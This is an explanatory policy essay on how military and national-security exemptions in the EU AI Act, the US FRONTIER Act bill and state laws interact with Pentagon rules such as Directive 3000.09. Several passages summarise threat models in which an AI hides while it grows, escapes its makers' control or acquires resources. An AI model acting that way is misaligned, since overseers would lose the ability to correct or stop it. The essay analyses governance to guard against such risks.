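# Military and civilian origins of advanced AI, and where safety restraints apply

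## What is the argument about military origins, and what does it assume?

Governments have begun to write safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but many of these rules exempt military and national security work. Armed forces buy AI from companies, and some advisers to the US government want the state to build its own. If a defence programme produces the most consequential AI, the safety rules may not apply to it, and something else would have to restrain the people in charge.

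Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Dafoe (2022), a political scientist who works on AI governance, thought it could alter welfare, wealth and power more in the coming decades than either the industrial or the nuclear revolution did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect the large effects to take decades, with people and organisations mostly keeping control throughout.

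A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude, made by the company Anthropic, is an example. Frontier models always exist, whether or not any of them turns out to be transformative, and lawmakers find them easier to define than transformative AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sent to committee in July, concerns frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", a phrase that fits a company better than an army laboratory. In a statement from the office of Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, one congressman described its targets as a handful of companies with very large research budgets.

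Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear technology is the usual comparison, but *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (Csernatoni, 2024) points out that these uses are far harder to tell apart for AI than for physical items like nuclear weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between civilian and military AI "unusually small" and notes that many weapons already in the field rely on models and tools from civilian research.

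A safety restraint is anything that can stop, delay or change the development or use of an AI system because the system is dangerous. The definition is deliberately broad and includes laws, contract clauses and orders from a general. A budget cut counts only if danger was the reason for it.

### Earlier versions

Concern about military use of AI is older than any law on AI safety. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the 1960s chatbot Eliza, warned that militaries would inevitably adapt civilian advances in AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* recounts. Readers kept asking the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, Sawyer (1991) answered that nobody was building such laws into machines. He doubted that anybody would,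 because the military paid for so much of the research and wanted ways to harm people on "the other side". Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* later made the same point about armed drones.

Sawyer's remark proves less than it seems to, because lethality and loss of control are different dangers. A weapon that kills the people its operators aim it at is lethal but under control, and armies have strong reasons to want weapons they can control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily correct. Sawyer also criticized civilian industry, listing tobacco, cars and nuclear power as businesses that had all resisted safeguards imposed from outside.

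In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro focused on the problem of control. He argued that military and economic pressures push designers to build autonomous systems quickly and to make them approximately rational. Rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves, so he thought they would probably do harm unless designed very carefully. He proposed using mathematical proof to build limited systems that are safe, then building more powerful ones in stages, with high confidence in safety at each stage.

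*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger, argues that the first self-improving AI to pull ahead would probably belong to a military and would have a "distorted value system". An AI that has to escape its makers must hide while it grows, which is hard, so one whose makers help it will grow faster. The makers most willing to help an AI gain power over the outside world are probably military ones. This argument depends on a long chain of assumptions, and the chapter's own survey of the field fits it poorly. Turchin and Denkenberger found that the main race was between companies and universities, and that militaries had rarely paid for fundamental research. They answer that militaries seize promising research once others have begun it, then speed it up with money and concentrated effort, as they did with nuclear, rocket and computer technology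 in the 1940s.

These arguments all concern motive or momentum. The legal form of the argument came later, once there were AI laws that could exempt military systems. Csernatoni described a "perilous regulatory void" around military AI in 2024, the year the European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act without covering military systems.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the present form runs as follows.

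1. Transformative AI may come from a military programme.
2. Civilian safety rules exempt military programmes.
3. Nothing equally strong takes the place of those rules inside a military programme.
4. So safety restraints would be missing where they matter most.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and each can be false while the other two are true.

The first premise is that a military may develop advanced AI first. That remains possible, but militaries do not lead today. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observes that powerful AI is coming from the private sector, unlike nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was involved from early on. US policy assumes the same. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to adapt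 commercial or open-source AI, and lets them develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. If the premise turns out to be false, the exemptions will remain in place but will matter mainly for how armies use AI that others made.

The second premise has the best documentation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it covers. These exemptions can be narrower than they look. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* examines the EU exclusion, which covers only systems that serve military, defence or national security purposes "exclusively", so a general-purpose model that also has civilian customers would not obviously qualify. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian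 Life*, quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who holds that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. If every military model also had civilian uses, the second premise would fail, even if a military had built the model and had no safety rules of its own.

Premise 3 is the hardest to check, and most of the disagreement is about it. The twenty-jurisdiction survey left defence out of its counts because governments often don't publish defence rules, and an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Gambula told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, treating established military safety standards as more demanding than what AI companies call safety. It argues that the risks of general-purpose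 models would have been easy to see if the military had applied its own procedures to its trials of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues counter that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI, and that existing certification procedures were made for conventional weapons, whose behaviour does not drift after delivery. Both sides may be right, since a service can have decades of good practice in testing whether a missile fires when it should, but very little in dealing with a model that fails in terrain not covered by its tests. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, adds a reason for pessimism, which is that liability, regulators and outside scrutiny all weaken in the military setting.

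The phrase "equally strong" also makes premise 3 a comparison, so the premise can fail if civilian rules are weak and therefore easy to match. US federal rules have been weak. Hastings-Woodhouse counts President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, but companies join it voluntarily, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). If federal law is the only standard, a defence programme escapes few restraints. The argument is stronger in the EU, where defence programmes are exempt from a substantial law.

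Even if all three premises hold, the claim "where they matter most" needs support. It assumes that a military project would be at least as dangerous as a civilian one, and that rules on development would reduce the danger. Development matters in particular, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, because a thief could steal a model, or its makers could misuse it, while it is still in the laboratory, and a sufficiently capable model could escape human control before its training is complete. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a single national project might make a later halt simpler, because fewer developers would have to agree to it. Such a project could have fewer rules than a civilian company and still be easier to stop, if whoever runs it wants to stop.

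### Three routes into military hands

How much of the argument applies depends on how a military comes to have advanced AI.

A defence or intelligence body may develop the system itself, running or directing the work from the start. The premises then apply in full. No public evidence suggests that such a programme leads the field, though Turchin and Denkenberger caution that the public would learn of a secret one years late. NSPM-11 does call for a plan to give national security agencies advanced, highly secure computing facilities, which an internal programme would need.

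A state may also take over civilian AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse describes one legal mechanism, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed. A government that used these powers to corner the supply of computing power would in effect ban large training runs outside its own project, without nationalising any company. It is disputed whether the powers extend that far without the approval of Congress or the courts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes a milder version, in which the state backs one developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,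 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers a partnership of allied governments and companies, partly because a purely national project has more incentive to hurry. A takeover could remove the protection of civilian rules from a model partway through its development.

The third route is sale, and it is the one in heavy use. Sullivan recounts that in mid-2025 the US Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. On February 27, 2026, the department labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had placed limits on military use. Less than a day later, US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in opening their operations in Iran. When a model is sold, it has been through whatever civilian rules exist before the military uses it. Premise 1 is then false,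 strictly speaking, which leaves a narrower worry about how the military uses the model.

Selling AI to a government can gradually turn into a government takeover. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* interprets the Anthropic dispute as part of an attempt by Washington to reclaim control of frontier AI through economic coercion, with little mention of regulation.

### Where a restraint can sit

A restraint on any of these routes has to sit somewhere, and there are eight main places.

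- A statute, such as the EU's AI Act, binds whoever its text covers.
- An outside regulator is independent of the programme and has legal power to inspect it or give it orders.
- Courts can order a halt or award damages, if somebody has the right to sue. Sullivan notes that the state secrets privilege can keep the evidence from them.
- Company policy lasts as long as the company likes. OpenAI's ban on military and warfare uses ended in January 2024, when the company rewrote its guidelines.
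- A contract between a company and a military can limit use. It can equally remove limits: under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on.
- An internal directive is an order from the top of the organisation, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.
- The law of war governs conduct in armed conflict. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military AI.
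- A treaty on military AI would bind the states that join it. What exists so far is softer: at a summit in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed a non-binding text, the United States and China not among them, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) reports.

Three questions help to compare them: who has the authority to impose the restraint, who can see whether the programme keeps to it, and who can stop the programme if it doesn't.

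Biden's executive order did well on the first two and badly on the third. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It did not require any particular test, so the government saw results only from the tests companies chose to run. Nor did it require anyone to halt after a bad result.

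Under NSPM-11, by contrast, the president clearly has authority over the agencies. The memorandum calls for controllable AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The people who can check this are mostly inside the government, and part of the policy is in a classified annex. Nothing in the memorandum prevents the president and commanders from continuing a programme, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so only the chain of command can stop one.

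Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government-run project is meant to meet all three tests at once. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of each new model. Technical staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. The board could refuse the next training run even if the project's leaders wanted to continue. The board's power would depend on a statute that Congress has not passed.

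## Which AI safety laws exempt military programmes?

The European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts military systems. The United States Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, does not mention the armed forces. Even so, nearly all of the bill would not apply to a Pentagon laboratory, because of how it defines a developer and measures a developer's finances. Much more of it would apply to a company that built the same model for the Pentagon.

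### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are sold, installed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. The exemption extends to systems that stay outside the Union but produce results used inside it for the same purposes. For example, a foreign supplier could use AI on its own servers to analyse satellite images for a European army.

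Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the reasons for the military and national security exclusions. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts consult them when interpreting the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. Recital 24 bases the military exclusion partly on the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy, and partly on the reason already mentioned, that public international law is the better framework. It bases the national security exclusion on the treaty rule that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and on the operational needs of national security agencies.

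Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous the systems are. The treaty argument is about who may regulate, and a member state could still pass its own safety law for military AI. The argument from international law is reasonable for a targeting system but weak for the kind of system people worry a military programme might produce. This is because the law of war mostly governs what armed forces do in a conflict and hardly applies to a training run in peacetime.

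Because of the word "exclusively", a supplier that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. The Act does not cover the armed forces' military use of that system, or their use of a civilian product for defence, whether or not they modify it.

The recital also covers military systems used, even temporarily, for purposes that are not exempt, such as law enforcement. If a police force borrows an army's software for recognising faces in drone footage for a week, the Act applies. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose, here the police, must make it comply unless it already does. This is awkward because the police had no part in choosing the training data or testing the software, and nothing in the recital obliges the army to hand over its records. The police might have to return the system to stay within the law.

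The border between police work and national security is also vague. The recital treats law enforcement and public security as regulated and national security as exempt, but does not explain how to tell them apart. A counter-terrorism unit could plausibly claim that its work falls in either category.

### Models as opposed to systems

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is what people use, usually a model with an interface and other software. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which depends on whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing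 operations. Their makers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Read literally, the military exemption does not cover models. If a company supplied a general-purpose model only to soldiers, the model would still be regulated, even though the system containing it would be exempt.

This gap in the exemption is smaller than it seems, because the Act's duties on models begin when the maker places a model on the EU market. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. A defence ministry that trains a model on its own computers and never supplies it to anybody has not placed it on the market, so it needs no exemption. A company that keeps a model purely for its own researchers has probably not placed it on the market either.

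It is hard to say whether the Act's duties on models apply to a contractor that trains a model for a single ministry. Supplying the model for payment looks like placing it on the market, so the duties should apply. The ministry would presumably answer that the model is only a component of an exempt system, and that national security is its own responsibility in any case. The text of the Act supports both sides. Nationalist politics aside, the ministry also holds the evidence, and a regulator in Brussels would find it hard to examine a classified model against a government's wishes.

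### Who counts as a developer under the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security oversee frontier developers. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Somebody must also make the model available or use it in that commerce. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later substantial modification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

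A Pentagon laboratory that trains a model for soldiers and sells nothing fits this definition badly and probably falls outside the bill. American courts are slow to apply a general word like "entity" to the federal government unless Congress has clearly told them to. A lawyer could still argue that the laboratory buys chips and electricity across state lines, and that the courts have often read "commerce" broadly.

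The heavier duties also depend on a developer's gross revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. A developer must meet both thresholds to enter a tier. Congressional appropriations are not revenue in the ordinary sense, so a government laboratory could spend $20 billion on a model and still not count as large.

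### The exclusion for federal activity

The clause in the FRONTIER Act closest to a defence exemption is in its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

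This exempts certain risks, but the bill still covers developers. If an American air strike planned with a model lawfully killed 60 enemy soldiers, the model's maker would not have had to treat those deaths as a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the exemption would apply if a model evaded control while a contractor was training it for the Pentagon. The government would have lawfully ordered the training, but the escape would hardly be a government activity. I expect the contractor's lawyers and the Under Secretary would disagree about it.

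 Unlawful federal activity stays within the definition, which would leave a company to judge in advance whether its customer will obey the law.

Some duties do not depend on catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for federal activity does not affect them. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control of the model, whether or not they involve catastrophic risk. A contractor that lost control of a model built for the Pentagon would therefore have to tell the Department of Commerce.

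### Secret work

The drafters expected some secret customers. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments before or when it deploys the model. If the customer has imposed confidentiality for national security reasons, the developer may delay publication until it first deploys the model without such terms. It must still send the report to the Under Secretary, a civilian official, by the time of the secret deployment. If a model only ever goes to secret customers, the public would never see the report.

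Developers may also redact their published documents to protect national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

The FRONTIER Act gives less detail on how outsiders would inspect classified work. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and may impose security rules on the auditor to protect national security. Very large developers must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether their precautions are adequate. The bill allows security rules for these verifiers only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and it has no procedure for giving them security clearances. A verifier without clearance would have to record in its report that it could not see part of the work. The bill's only provision on classified material lets the Secretary of Commerce attach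 a classified annex to notices sent to Congress. Those notices go to the commerce and judiciary committees, but not to the armed services or intelligence committees.

### The power to stop a contractor

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could also face up to ten years in prison.

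These orders would apply to a defence contractor as to any other frontier developer, subject to the argument about lawful federal activity. They would also be the only way for any federal department or officer, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Taken literally, that clause would prevent a Pentagon programme manager from halting a contractor's training run for fear of a disaster, and the manager would have to ask the Secretary of Commerce to halt it.

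The drafters were probably thinking of a government that shuts down companies by decree, and a court might well decide that a customer keeps its ordinary right to stop work. The manager could also give a different reason, such as cost. Still, the clause would give a civilian department a power to stop contractors' work and might take such a power away from the Pentagon, which suggests that the bill does not simply leave defence to the military.

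### One model, three developers

Suppose three American developers each train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the July bill's threshold. The first, a Pentagon laboratory, has no revenue. The second, a contractor that works only for the Pentagon, has taken in $4 billion over three years and spent $3 billion on AI. The third, a company that sells to the public, has taken in $40 billion and spent $30 billion. The table shows where each would stand under the bill, and under the EU's AI Act if it supplied the model in Europe.

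| Developer | Tier in the July bill | Main duties in the July bill | EU duties on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon laboratory | Probably none | Probably none | None while it keeps the model to itself |
| Pentagon contractor | Large | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, incident reports, deployment report that may stay secret | Disputed if it supplies only a defence ministry |
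| Company selling to the public | Very large | The contractor's duties, with a public deployment report, plus a licensed verifier | Full duties for systemic risk |

If a court did treat the laboratory as a frontier developer, the laboratory would have only the lightest duties. It would have to report safety incidents and, if it gave the model to a third party, write a deployment report. Another office of the same department might not count as a third party. Enforcement would also be odd, since the US Attorney General would have to sue another federal department. A state attorney general who sued would face the federal government's immunity from suit.

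The contractor must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. About every three months, it must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. However, the framework could leave out whatever the armed forces lawfully do with the model. The contractor also does not need a licensed verifier, because its revenue and spending are both too low. A subsidiary of a big technology company would need one, because the bill includes the finances of affiliates.

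Whether the bill applies to a contractor depends on who legally counts as the developer. The United States has long paid private organisations to run government-owned laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. If a contractor's staff trained a model on government computers under an officer's direction, the contractor could say that the government had trained it. The bill covers any entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model, which may be broad enough to include both the contractor and the government. But applying it to the government would raise the same problem as applying it to the laboratory.

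A company that sells to the public must meet every duty in the bill. Its verifier must report at least every six months and examine internal use as well as public releases. Selling the same model to the Pentagon would not remove these duties. The bill's safety duties would therefore apply before and after the sale in the most common arrangement in 2026, in which a military buys a model that also has civilian customers.

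### Civilian models below the threshold

If all three developers had used slightly less than 10^26 operations, none would have had duties under the bill for that model. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a highly capable model could fall below that threshold.

The July bill would make this hard to correct. It requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware when reviewing the threshold, but lets the Under Secretary only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of the American threshold and would cover some of the models that the bill misses.

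A company near the training-compute threshold would therefore avoid more federal duties by training efficiently than by taking a Pentagon contract. Critics who compare an unregulated military programme with a regulated civilian one assume that the civilian model would be regulated, which may not be true.

### What Congress has done with the bill

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House science committee. A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee session to amend it. Subramanyam also wanted new language on containing AI after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

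By December 4 the bill had a revised version and two competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as Trahan's, with Obernolte still in talks but not formally signed on. Its duties and exclusions may differ from those in the July version. The competitors are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. None has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

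The newer proposals would require much more of civilian developers. MONITOR would make companies get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this close to what the Trump administration already does in practice. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

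A defence exemption would matter more if civilian rules were stronger. Under the July bill, a government laboratory would mainly avoid paperwork, inspections and the risk of an emergency order. If Congress passed something like SAFE but left out government laboratories, a company might have to slow down while a military programme continued at full speed.

### State laws

Binding American law on frontier models comes from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, with a federal draft from June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act. All three state texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York usually allows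 72 hours. Its fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. New York also requires large developers to keep a current statement of their ownership on file with the state.

The federal drafters took much of their language from these state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the states' but omitted their "single incident" requirement, which the July bill restored. The July bill's exclusion for lawful federal activity probably has a counterpart in California's law, because so much of the rest of the bill comes from there.

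Even without an exemption, these state laws would not apply to a federal laboratory, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations unless Congress agrees. Contractors have less protection. States can generally apply their laws to companies that work for the federal government, if they do not single those companies out or obstruct federal work. A company training a model in California for the Pentagon might therefore need a safety framework under state law, and could end up in court over how much of it a secret contract allowed the company to publish.

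The July bill would have changed this by barring states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The December proposals all let stronger state laws stand. If one of them passed, contractors could face two sets of civilian rules, while the government's own laboratories might not be subject to either.

### Other countries

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds recurring defence exemptions, but most of the jurisdictions it covers have few binding rules from which a military could be exempted. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to concern how people use an AI system as what the system can do. Nearly all the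 bodies that evaluate AI lack the power to act on their findings.

The study covers only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, so their exemptions matter mostly for the AI that militaries buy and use. A military laboratory that did train a frontier model in one of them would not need an exemption in most cases, because civilian law there usually places no binding duties on developers.

Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts AI used only for national defence or national security, with the details set by presidential decree. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty open to countries outside Europe, also exempts national defence. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. An army laboratory that trained a model for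 its own use would therefore fall outside the measures even without a military exemption, as would a company that kept a model to itself.

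## What rules apply inside a defence programme instead?

A Pentagon laboratory outside civilian law still has to follow the Pentagon's own rules. Those for autonomous weapons are detailed, and in one respect stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before troops receive it, whereas the bill would let a company train a frontier model without prior permission. The rules are much less detailed for a general-purpose model that is not part of a weapon.

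### How an autonomous weapon gets approved

The main rulebook is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. Telling a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not count as choosing a specific group.

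Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches for enemy tanks and destroys them without human approval. Three officials must approve the project before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the drone will stay within the time and area its operators intend, and break off or request instructions if it can't. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

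The Army then has to test the drone's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and after any later software change they must check that the critical safety features still work. The directive asks the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the goals of the mission, which is less strict than requiring the lowest possible risk.

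Before troops receive the drone, lawyers must fully review whether it complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The three officials then review it a second time, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They must confirm that operators can switch the drone's functions off, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. If they refuse approval, the Army may not field it.

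After that, responsibility passes to the people who order or operate the drone, who must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". It also claims that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not require this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon allows for weapons without an operator in the loop. It also does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office that receives the requests for review, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

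Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews, and neither do supervised systems that protect bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. Other parts of the directive require testing and a legal review, and the waiver clause does not mention either, so both should still apply.

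Everyone involved in the reviews works for the federal government, including the members of the working group that advises the three officials. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees, with its reasons and expected duration. The provision does not require a report for ordinary approvals.

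### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything else that is not a weapon system. A Pentagon laboratory could therefore train a frontier model to write code, analyse intelligence and plan operations without either senior review. If engineers later put the model into the Army's drone, the reviewers would examine it as one component of a weapon, long after its training.

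Even a model made specially for a weapon might finish training before the three officials first review it, because formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. This timing makes sense for a missile, which threatens few people while unfinished, but less sense for a frontier model, which could escape control or attract thieves while still in the laboratory.

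Targeting software is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 definitions, a program that ranks targets for an officer to choose from is at most semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from the senior reviews even if the officer accepts every suggestion. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants new definitions but would keep the basic scheme.

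The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, are broader. One is that AI should be "governable", so that people can switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Another is that each AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. That suits software for spotting vehicles in satellite photographs. But a general-purpose model is valuable because nobody has to list its uses beforehand, so testers would struggle to decide when they had covered them all.

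A programme called Responsible AI is supposed to turn the principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February. The programme's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the council get a formal charter, which the Department of Defense had already told it to do in the programme's 2022 founding plan.

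GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases the respondents knew of no requirement that matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These cases show that a project can start without anyone turning the principles into requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department had reported 378 uses in all, so the ten selected cases cannot show how common the problem is.

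### Who does the testing

The services test their own weapons, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides an independent check from a Pentagon office outside the service that wants the weapon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September the office was back up to 45 posts.

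The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list only because they had completed their tests or been cancelled. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for emerging technologies and added units for cyber and space. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not identify a case of this.

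Directive 3000.09 still requires testing after these cuts, whether or not the independent office oversees a programme, but a service will more often judge its own tests. The problem is worse on the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, where the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO that services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests that the law requires.

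In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI model assessment team by June 2026 and, by June 2027, to produce a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. These requirements suit frontier models better than Directive 3000.09, which is about weapons. Because they are in a statute, a defence secretary cannot cancel them as he could a directive. However, the framework's deadline is still months away, and the team will work for the same secretary who wants the models quickly.

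The act also created a steering committee to consider general and transformative AI. The committee advises on strategy and investment, so it is unlikely to stop a programme.

### What the June memorandum adds

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay".
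- Adaptation: they should prefer commercial or open-source AI to building their own.
- Assurance: the AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and vendors must not be able to disable it.
- Accountability: they may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

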